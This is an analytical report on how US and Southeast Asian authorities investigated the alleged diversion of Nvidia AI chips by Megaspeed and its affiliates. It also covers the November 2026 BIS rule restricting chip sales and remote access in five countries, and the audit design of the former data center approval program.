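Nvidia spot-checked Megaspeed's sites in Southeast Asia in 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The other chips could have been at sites Nvidia did not visit, in storage or in China, and spot checks cannot establish which. In December Nvidia planned to return soon, but by April 2026 it would not say whether its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites in recent months, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres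 выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*.

Cotton's letter also describes a visit by US officials to a Malaysian data center, where they found controlled chips still in boxes. The letter doesn't give the date of the visit or the number of chips. Boxed chips may be waiting for power or cooling, but they are also the easiest to move. A second visit some months later, with the serial numbers from the first, would have been more informative.

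BIS's best-documented check was a voluntary post-shipment verification in Singapore on June 24, 2025, which Alice Huang attended. Neither government has published what the officials examined or concluded. The officials could interview Huang and ask for documents, but there was probably little hardware to count, because the servers Singapore was investigating had only passed through on their way to Malaysia.

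MITI has not given dates or results for its visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant. On November 13, 2026, it denied ever having cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. It said in a statement that the visits were part of its regular monitoring of data centers and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared" (*Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, The Business Times).

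The ministry is right about what such a visit can prove. Without import records or a right to see customer lists, its officials could have found nothing wrong in a hall full of running servers and still not known whether other servers had gone to China or whether Alibaba was using the ones they saw. Megaspeed could then have said truthfully that the visit found no evidence against it.

MITI could prevent this kind of misunderstanding by giving the company a short written report after each visit. The report would list which halls the officials entered, how many serial numbers they recorded, which purchase records they checked those numbers against, and what they did not examine. If the company later boasted about the visit, a bank or supplier could ask to see the report.

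Indonesian police made a more intrusive search in 2026, at the FBI's request. At the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary, they found server racks, apparently still packed, and no AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). An unnamed Indonesian official said investigators believed that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had gone to Indonesia and much of it then on to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks show that no chips were in use at that site, but not that any had been there. The official's account is also hard to reconcile with the many shipments to Speedmatrix in Malaysia.

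On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to count all its AI chips and verify its compliance with US export law. It did not disclose how many chips it owned or what BIS had examined (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). The count will be much more reliable if the lawyers get the serial numbers from the server makers, since a list from Megaspeed could leave out chips that are missing.

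### Seventeen months between Nvidia's ban and Washington's

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the BIS check in June. The two departments published this chronology in November 2026, and Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* summarized it.

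Nvidia hardware kept reaching Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Speedmatrix received a shipment of Nvidia baseboards, the circuit boards that carry the chips, on November 18, 2025, according to trade records cited in The Business Times' *马来西亚否认已为Megaspeed开脱，正在调查芯片非法再出口问题*. The Indonesian subsidiary's imports from server makers, including a unit of Taiwan's Gigabyte, continued into 2026. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered the subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Some deliveries may have come from orders or stock from before the ban. But a private ban list works only if server makers and distributors know about it and apply it to every affiliate.

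BIS did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which is public and legally binding, until November 23, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted the company listed for months and that Commerce "has the pen". The delay may have been diplomatic. BIS had listed no new companies since October 2025 and had held off on listing more than 100 others while the administration tried to avoid a confrontation with China, as Reuters reported in The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Democratic lawmakers are also investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

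A personal scandal seems to have forced the decision. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China denies the accusation. Lawmakers and Bessent then publicly criticized Commerce for not having listed Megaspeed. No announcement that month suggests that officials had just found new evidence about where the chips were.

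BIS listed seven companies: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four affiliates and Apex. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. BIS will review license applications to supply them under a presumption of denial. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

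Lawyers may argue about how far the listing reaches. McGuire pointed out that it lacks the footnote BIS often uses to extend a ban to foreign-made goods containing US technology, which could matter for servers built in Taiwan. BIS rejected this narrower reading and said that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip, wherever made, is now unlawful, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS also listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, although MITI says it is an Indonesian company with no data center business in Malaysia, so a supplier that screens customers by country could miss it.

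Landlords have reacted too. In late November, DayOne told its banks that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, and in February 2026 Bridge dropped Megaspeed and gave the 68.4 megawatts to another cloud company. Ending the contracts protects the landlords, but the servers then have to be moved elsewhere. In April it was still unclear what had happened to the Nvidia servers seen at Bridge's sites the previous autumn. Officials would be much more likely to detect a diversion if they recorded serial numbers at DayOne before the move, and again wherever the servers went next, than if they arrived after the hall was empty.

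### The rack in Shanghai

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a GB300 NVL72, a server rack containing 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and assembled by Gigabyte, was at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg had not seen the rack. It found the serial numbers in Chinese financial documents because a local company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged the rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026).

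Three days later Gigabyte said it had matched the numbers to its shipping records and had delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample unit, with the necessary export permits, The Rakyat Post reported. The customer had signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai and had since sent the same customer more equipment in small quantities, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation and will stop supplying them if it finds a breach.

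Gigabyte has not named the customer, but said it is not one of the seven companies on the Entity List. Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed diverted the rack, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*. The only link to Megaspeed is therefore Alice Huang's connection to the building.

It is not public whether the Malaysian customer ever installed the rack, sold it on or only supplied a delivery address. If the rack went straight from Malaysia to China, it left after Malaysia introduced its export permit in July 2025, so MITI could check whether anyone had applied for one. The loan is oddly large. At $31,000 each, 72 chips would cost about $2.2 million, a sixth of the amount borrowed. Blackwell Ultra chips are newer and cost more, but the lender probably also had other collateral or valued the rack at a very high Chinese price.

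The case is strong evidence that at least some of these machines reach China, although one rack is a tiny part of a trade worth billions. Jensen Huang had argued that a rack this large and heavy would be difficult to smuggle. Other racks may also have reached China. Reuters found central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise money, much of it at the same data center. Some of the equipment may not have contained restricted chips.

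The serial numbers identified the first buyer within days, something years of inspections had not done for Megaspeed's missing chips. But Gigabyte could trace the rack only because a borrower in China had put the numbers in a document that journalists could read, and a smuggler who does not need a loan can avoid disclosing them this way. A manufacturer could look for missing racks earlier by asking customers for a dated inventory a few months after delivery and sending someone to check a sample. Gigabyte has promised deeper checks on buyers' origins and shareholders, which would help identify front companies but would not show whether a genuine buyer had resold a rack.

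### How Singapore prosecutes chip diversion

Singapore appears in many of these transactions because companies often order through a regional office there and have the goods delivered elsewhere. Invoices to Singapore made up 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its fiscal year to January 2025, but only about 1 percent of its chips physically came to the country, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Most of the difference is ordinary business, but it makes the billing address of little use for finding the hardware. Nvidia now reports sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, which better shows who buys the chips but still not where they go.

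Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but in April 2025 it warned companies against using the city to evade them, as WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025) reported. It prosecutes such cases under its own laws against fraud and false declarations. If a buyer tells Dell that it will use the servers itself and then passes them to someone else, Singapore can treat that as a fraud on Dell, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

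This approach lets Singapore punish the deception behind many diversions without adopting US policy on China. But prosecutors need to prove what the buyer told the supplier. A buyer that told the truth has not committed this kind of fraud, even if the shipment breaks US law. Renting chips to a Chinese company would also not be an offense under this theory unless someone had lied about it.

The first cases followed an anonymous tip. On February 26, 2025, police raided 22 locations, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers from Dell and Super Micro. The transactions were worth $390 million, according to The Business Times' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, woman tied to affair with Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*. Two of the men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were executives of the Aperia group of companies. The third, Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

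The case has since grown, but no verdict has been reported. Prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. In July they added money laundering charges against the three executives and charged four companies. They allege that from November 2023 to February 2025 the executives falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Police seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a house worth S$55 million. Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting the charges, and their lawyers have asked that the "regulatory flux" of the period be taken into account.

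On November 12 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Two companies linked to Shi had bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million, allegedly with reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of crime. The case returns to court on January 4, 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If the total was close to $100 million, each server cost about $109,000, well below the roughly $180,000 per server for those Malaysian customs seized in June 2026. Some of the 917 servers may therefore have held fewer or older AI chips, or none, and the authorities do not claim that all of them contained Nvidia processors.

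Singapore separately investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations in server purchases. Police questioned Alice Huang on the day of the BIS check and kept her passport for eight months. In February 2026 they concluded they had too little evidence to charge her over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people besides Huang, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

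### What the governments did not share

Singapore could not find out by itself whether the declarations were false. It knew the servers had gone to Malaysia, but it needed evidence from Malaysia about what happened to them next and from the supplier about what the buyer had promised. In March 2025, its home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States about the final destination of the servers in the Aperia case, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

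Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since the previous year, and Singaporean police and customs had been investigating it since February. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it learned of the US interest only on June 24, the day of the BIS check. On July 7 it asked US officials for help getting records from Super Micro, which it said had given only limited cooperation. From September it repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI, and says it still received little.

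Super Micro disputes this. According to RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026), the company says it cooperated openly with the authorities in Singapore, Taiwan and the United States and that Megaspeed was never its customer. Super Micro's servers could still have reached Megaspeed through an intermediary, so its shipping records would be useful either way.

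US prosecutors may have held back because they were investigating Super Micro's sales themselves, but this is a guess. In March 2026 they charged the company's co-founder in the separate case involving a Southeast Asian buyer. When asked about Singapore's complaint, the Justice Department referred to its announcement of those charges and the FBI did not reply, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. Singapore returned Alice Huang's passport without having seen the records it had asked for.

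Malaysia was even less involved. On November 10, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because his ministry, MITI, had no credible evidence and no formal foreign request. Three days later, MITI was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had reexported any chips. The Straits Times reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that day that there was no indication it had, and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. Singapore's earlier inquiries may have been informal, or may have concerned only the Aperia servers. Either way, Malaysia, where most of the known hardware had arrived, began tracing it about two years after the US investigation opened.

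Singapore and the United States are now working on a way to share information so that, in Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's words, "America can do its own enforcement". Neither government has published the terms. The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that Wong confirmed Singapore had not received all the information it had requested. In a case like Megaspeed, serial numbers would be the most useful information to exchange. They would come from the server makers' lists of what they sold, Singapore's records of what passed through and Malaysia's records of what it found in each hall. Malaysia would need to take part, and its officials would first have to start recording the numbers.

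## The US rule of November 2026 on data centers and five countries

Until November 19, 2026, most companies in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore could buy AI chips without a US license, and many rented them to Chinese customers. On that day, BIS restricted both the purchases and the rentals through an interim final rule. Such a rule takes effect before the agency has collected comments, so BIS is accepting them until January 19, 2027, and may still revise the rule.

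The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the work, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes BIS's unusual statement about who wrote the rule as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

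### Licenses for sales to five countries

A seller now needs a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will consider US security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls, and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement when deciding on each application. A Thai buyer's chances therefore depend partly on Thailand's export law, which does not yet require licenses for AI servers.

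There is an exception for US companies. No license is necessary if the company that receives or uses the chips has its headquarters in the United States, or has an ultimate parent there. The seller must instead send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month, with:

- the parties to the sale and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
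- the TPP, the quantity and the date

BIS can use these reports to work out how many chips American companies have sent to Johor, which the Malaysian government cannot do from its own records. But the list does not include serial numbers, so an inspector could check the number of chips in a data center against the reports but could not tell whether they were the chips reported.

The exception treats American buyers as low-risk. That is reasonable for a company like Microsoft, but Janford Realtor, an alleged front company, was also in the US, in Florida. A similar front could claim the exception for a data center in Malaysia, although the seller would have to name the front in a report.

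### The 12 million TPP limit

The second part of the rule applies worldwide. A seller needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China matters most for data centers in Southeast Asia.

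For the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so 758 chips exceed it

Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222.2, so 223 chips exceed it

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same results and converts them into quantities of equipment. Reaching the limit takes 95 servers with eight H100s each, or four GB300 NVL72 racks, the kind that Gigabyte traced from Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. Three such racks total 11.7 million TPP, just below the limit.

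This is a small amount of computing power for a commercial data center. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about 0.5 megawatts. Bridge Data Centres had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed. Even if half of that went to cooling and other equipment, the rest could power about 49,000 H100s, more than 60 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the limit.

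The limit applies to the capacity a customer can use at one time, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the limit and gets 36,400 chip-weeks of computing, while one that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds it. This makes the limit easier to audit, because an auditor can count the chips assigned to a customer without adding up hours of use, but it also allows long-running work.

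It is less clear whether an operator should add together the computing power that its Chinese customers rent. WilmerHale describes a total for all the covered companies at a site, while Katten writes of access for "a" company and advises operators to track each customer group. A cautious operator would use the total. If two unrelated Chinese tenants rent 400 H100s each, they have 12.7 million TPP together, which is over the limit, but only 6.3 million each.

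BIS reviews these license applications case by case, whereas it presumes that it will deny licenses for most direct sales to Chinese companies. This part of the rule makes no exception for American operators with data centers abroad. But National Law Review points out that chips in a data center inside the United States have never been exported, so the new rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents them there.

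### Linked sites, intermediaries and new tenants

BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share work and copy data as a single system. If a Chinese company has 500 H100s in Johor and 500 at a linked site in Singapore, it has access to 15.8 million TPP, which puts the operator over the limit.

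Unlinked sites count separately, so a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. Scattered chips are much less useful for training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but they are good enough for many smaller jobs. No single operator would know the total, and BIS could discover it only by comparing the operators' records.

The rule also covers indirect access. BIS's preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), includes customers from other countries that train AI models for a Chinese company, take part in the training, or provide models to such a company. A Singapore company that rents 1,000 H100s from a data center and supplies the resulting model to a Chinese retailer could therefore bring the data center's operator under the rule. To know whether the rule applies, the operator would have to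 ask what its customer sells and to whom.

If an operator begins to serve Chinese companies above the limit after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs a license even if it had no part in the original purchase. Anyone who ships chips without a license must tell the recipient about this requirement.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The seller has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer will get and what checks the seller made.

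The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but it would be hard to police. Chips that rank videos can also train a language model. An auditor would need records of the jobs the chips ran to detect the change, because a customer list or a count of servers would not reveal it. According to Katten, the preamble says that operators serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days and then need a license, which conflicts with the exemption.

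A data center that already provided "significant" computing power to Chinese companies also has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or it will "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. BIS did not define "significant", though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says important questions remain about which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

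### What sellers and operators have to find out

A seller needs a license under the 12 million TPP rule only if it knows of the Chinese use or is aware that it is highly probable. BIS now expects a seller that claims not to know to have evidence. For a server maker with a customer in Malaysia, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The data center operator checks whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls its customers, directly or indirectly.
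2. The server maker obtains information about those checks and keeps it, so that it can show it to BIS.
3. If the operator refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS treats this as a warning sign and presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use.
4. The server maker must then resolve the doubt before it ships.

The ownership question is broader than the headquarters test. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A check of Megaspeed's registered shareholder would have found only a Singapore holding company, so a seller would also need to ask who ran and who financed the business.

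Operators will also need better records. To know whether they are over the limit, they have to record how many chips of each model they have assigned to each customer, who ultimately owns that customer and which sites are linked. To detect indirect access, they also need to know what the customer does for others. A confidentiality agreement with a tenant does not remove the warning sign. Katten advises operators to write contracts that ban restricted use and resale and let the operator audit a tenant, suspend its service and end the contract.

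BIS did not say who should verify any of this. The seller must obtain information about the operator's checks, but it does not have to visit the data center or hire an independent auditor. The rule sets no inspection schedule, and it abolished a separate program for approving data centers. BIS can ask to see the records, but it would still have to check whether they were accurate.

This gives a dishonest operator an advantage over an honest one. If an honest operator says a contract prevents it from naming its tenants, its supplier has to stop, whereas a dishonest operator can supply a complete list of invented customers. Under the new rule, false leases and end-user records like those alleged in the Super Micro case would give the supplier a well-documented file, and the servers could still go to China.

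### Can BIS regulate a service?

The most serious legal objection is that BIS has authority over exports, and renting out computing power may not be an export. BIS itself took this view in 2009 and 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes its reasoning that a cloud provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

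BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it this authority, which suggests that it did not already have it. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House passed the current version in January 2026, partly because of a perceived gap in BIS's powers, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. That version has not become law.

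The best reply is that the rule mostly regulates the chips. A seller in California or Taiwan needs a license to ship hardware if the seller knows of a particular end use, and US export law has long restricted shipments based on what the buyer will do with the goods. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a license if the provider trained AI models for Chinese companies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). That warning rested on narrower rules about weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, but it also tied the license requirement to how the chips would be used.

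BIS's reply is fairly strong for a new shipment of servers to a data center with Chinese tenants, because goods are crossing a border. It is weaker when an operator signs a Chinese tenant for chips it already has. BIS can point out that a change of end use or end user counts as an in-country transfer, but the operator can answer that it still holds the chips and still uses them for the same purpose, renting out computing power.

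BIS's legal position is weakest for an operator that continues to serve an old customer. The operator must obtain a license by February even though nothing has moved and the use has not changed. WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition such a license would lift. However, BIS threatens to restrict future exports, and it can deny an operator more chips without proving that its existing service was illegal. That threat may be enough to make operators comply if they need new hardware every few years.

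### BIS's claim that renting was already restricted

BIS says part of the November 2026 rule is not new. Its 2023 rule already required a license for AI chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets "for" in the November preamble to mean "on behalf of". Under that interpretation, the 2023 rule would cover chips that a Chinese company bought through someone else, and chips in a data center where a Chinese company remotely used more than 50 percent of the computing power.

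This older test and the new limit apply to different data centers. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a data center, its share is 60 percent and the older test applies, but those chips have a TPP of 9.5 million, which is below the new limit. If it rents 2,000 of the H100s in a data center with 10,000, it has a 20 percent share and 31.7 million TPP, so only the new limit applies. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49 percent, just below the older test's threshold, but a large partner at 49 percent would be far over the new limit.

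The guidance of May 31, 2026 is of only limited help to BIS here. It confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight (2026) explained that the requirement covered the main categories of AI chips and servers when "destined to" companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) adds that the company's own location made no difference, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a license to receive chips. That is a separate question from whether a Malaysian company needed one because its tenant was Chinese.

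Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". BIS's reading of "for" is possible, especially where a Chinese company chose the servers and paid for them through an intermediary, but it is harder to accept for an ordinary rental. The 50 percent test was not in the 2023 text, and BIS's published advice on cloud computing supported the opposite reading. BIS also describes the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones, which suggests that the existing ones covered less.

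The dispute matters because BIS says companies that violated the older requirement should report themselves. An operator that does so may receive more lenient treatment, but it also gives BIS evidence of conduct the operator might have defended as lawful. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. If many operators report themselves, BIS will learn which Chinese companies have been renting chips and where, information that no government in the region has collected. But BIS's claim that past rentals were illegal may lead some operators to say as little as possible.

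### Why these five countries

The July 2025 draft of the country rule named only Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Bangkok Post. The final version added Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. BIS says it listed all five because they present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

Evidence supports this for the four Southeast Asian countries. Malaysian customs has seized servers in transit, and the Super Micro and Megaspeed investigations concern buyers in the region. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast in October that Southeast Asia would have about 75 percent of China's overseas AI computing by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. But that forecast is about renting, which the worldwide limit already covers, so it is a weaker argument for requiring a license for every sale. Brazil's inclusion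 is harder to explain from the best-known cases.

Any list of countries also gives smugglers a reason to route chips through countries that are not on it. C4ADS traced chip shipments to China through India, which is not one of the five. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but officials would usually learn about a new route after smugglers had used it. The 12 million TPP limit does apply in India, but it would not stop a front company there from sending the servers on to China, although doing so has been illegal since 2022.

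BIS also warns that it will consider import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. This threat may get more cooperation from a government like Malaysia's than another request for help. But it could also make officials less willing to publicize the smuggling they find, since each seizure is evidence of diversion through their country.

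### Who will enforce it

BIS has only 25 enforcement officials overseas. It will now receive applications for most AI chip sales to five more countries, monthly reports on the rest, and requests from data centers anywhere in the world that serve Chinese companies. Someone must also read the customer records behind these filings. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that controls on cloud computing will depend partly on how robust their technical enforcement is, but the rule gives BIS no technical means of seeing who is using a chip.

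The rule can work without BIS inspecting every data center. A small number of companies design the chips and build the servers, and they have much more to lose than a small distributor. If BIS can hold Nvidia, Dell and Super Micro responsible for what they should have known, these companies will do much of the screening and refuse doubtful buyers. This works best on operators that want to keep buying from them, and does little about servers that an operator already owns or buys second-hand.

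An official with limited time could start by comparing records that different companies produced. The seller's shipping list shows how many chips an operator received, the operator's electricity bills give a rough idea of how many are running, and its customer contracts show how many it has rented out. An operator that received 5,000 chips but can account for only 3,000 would be a better candidate for a visit than one chosen at random. BIS could make these comparisons much easier by putting serial numbers into license conditions and the monthly reports.

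### The pause in server shipments

Sellers reacted before BIS had made any known enforcement decision under the rule. In late November, Nvidia halted server deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a *Financial Times* report that relied on three people with knowledge of the matter. It is unclear whether the halt is temporary. Nvidia declined to comment.

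The pause suggests that the risk of liability can change a supplier's behavior quickly. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025. Some of that came from Taiwan and China, so the figure overstates what the company sells in the four countries, but the business at risk is still large. The pause is also blunt, because it holds up orders even from buyers with no Chinese customers, who might well get a license. It is not publicly known whether the pause applies to American companies, which do not need a license.

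Uncertainty about how to get a license seems to have strengthened the reaction. An executive at a cloud provider told the *Financial Times* that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply while the 90 days were running. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), shipments already aboard a carrier on November 19 can go ahead under the old rules if they arrive by December 21, but this doesn't help buyers whose servers had not yet shipped.

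Some projects that depend on Chinese tenants are already in trouble. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. CNA reports that some bankers have stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million for the project and that ByteDance might drop the deal. A data center that cannot get chips, or cannot rent them to its main customer, may be unable to repay its loans.

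Thailand has more than 60 operating data centers and about 30 under construction. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, warned that new projects might not be finished if they cannot get US approval for chips, The Thaiger reported. Kirida also said Thailand would scrutinize data centers that import high-end chips and act against any that reexport them. Singapore plans to negotiate trusted access to chips for its companies.

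The effect on Chinese companies will take longer to appear. The pause stops new servers from arriving, but those already in Southeast Asia can keep running. Operators that serve Chinese customers have until February 17 to get a license. If BIS grants many of these licenses, it will be able to set conditions on tenants and records at data centers that have never had any. If it grants few, operators will have to choose between their Chinese customers and their future supply of American chips.

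## What auditing a data center requires: approved data centers and the UAE agreement

If BIS wants to attach audit conditions to data center licenses, it can borrow from the validated end-user (VEU) program for data centers, which it abolished in the same November 2026 rule. The program let an operator get approved once and then receive AI chips without a license for each shipment, in return for regular reports and inspections. The United States has since given some companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) similar access with far fewer duties. Both arrangements are more useful as designs than as evidence of what audits find, because no inspection results from either are publicly known.

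### The program for approved data centers

BIS already had a VEU program for companies in China and India when it extended the idea to data centers in October 2024. It expected about ten applications, according to Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An applicant had to give BIS:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it
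- its plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff access
- an account of how much computing power each kind of use would need
- details of its network, its suppliers and any ties to companies on US blacklists

Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the application and considered whether the host government had given assurances about the safe use of the technology. The operator had to agree in advance to on-site reviews by US officials and could lose its approval if it refused them entry. Ordinary end-use checks are weaker because they depend on the company's cooperation at the time of the check.

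Approved operators had to report twice a year their chip inventory, when the chips had arrived and who had received them. They also had to list their customers and describe how each was using the computing power. They could not pass chips to anyone else in the country.

At first the program did not apply to the Southeast Asian hubs, because it covered only countries where AI chips needed a license, and Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not among them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a worldwide license requirement and split the program in two. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that BIS wanted to allow for data centers where the building's owner, its security provider, the chips' owner and the chips' users are different companies.

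Companies from the United States and 18 allies could apply for a universal approval, which covered sites in most of the world. Others could apply for a national approval, which covered one country and capped computing power. The rule in the Federal Register set that cap at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. The owner of the chips had to apply, and any other company that operated them needed its own approval. In a colocation building, this would have made the tenant responsible as well as the landlord.

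BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set out what approved operators had to do:

- report the number and type of chips at each site every February and August, including chips lost, damaged, moved or resold
- keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits of records and buildings
- document who held the chips in transit, check them on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days
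- dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify
- run guard patrols around the clock, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- vet everyone with unescorted access
- get an accredited private assessor to certify their cybersecurity every year

The guidelines were strict about security but weaker on counting chips. Operators were asked to report the quantities and types of their chips, but not serial numbers, so an operator that sent 500 H100s to China and bought 500 others second-hand could have reported the same total as before. The private assessor had to examine cybersecurity but did not have to count chips.

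Chips that an operator lost, broke or resold also stopped counting toward the national ceiling. This would have let operators replace broken hardware, but a dishonest one could have reported working chips as failed, sold them and bought more. Under the January 2025 version, operators also no longer had to tell BIS how customers used the computing power, and only those with national approvals had to list their customers.

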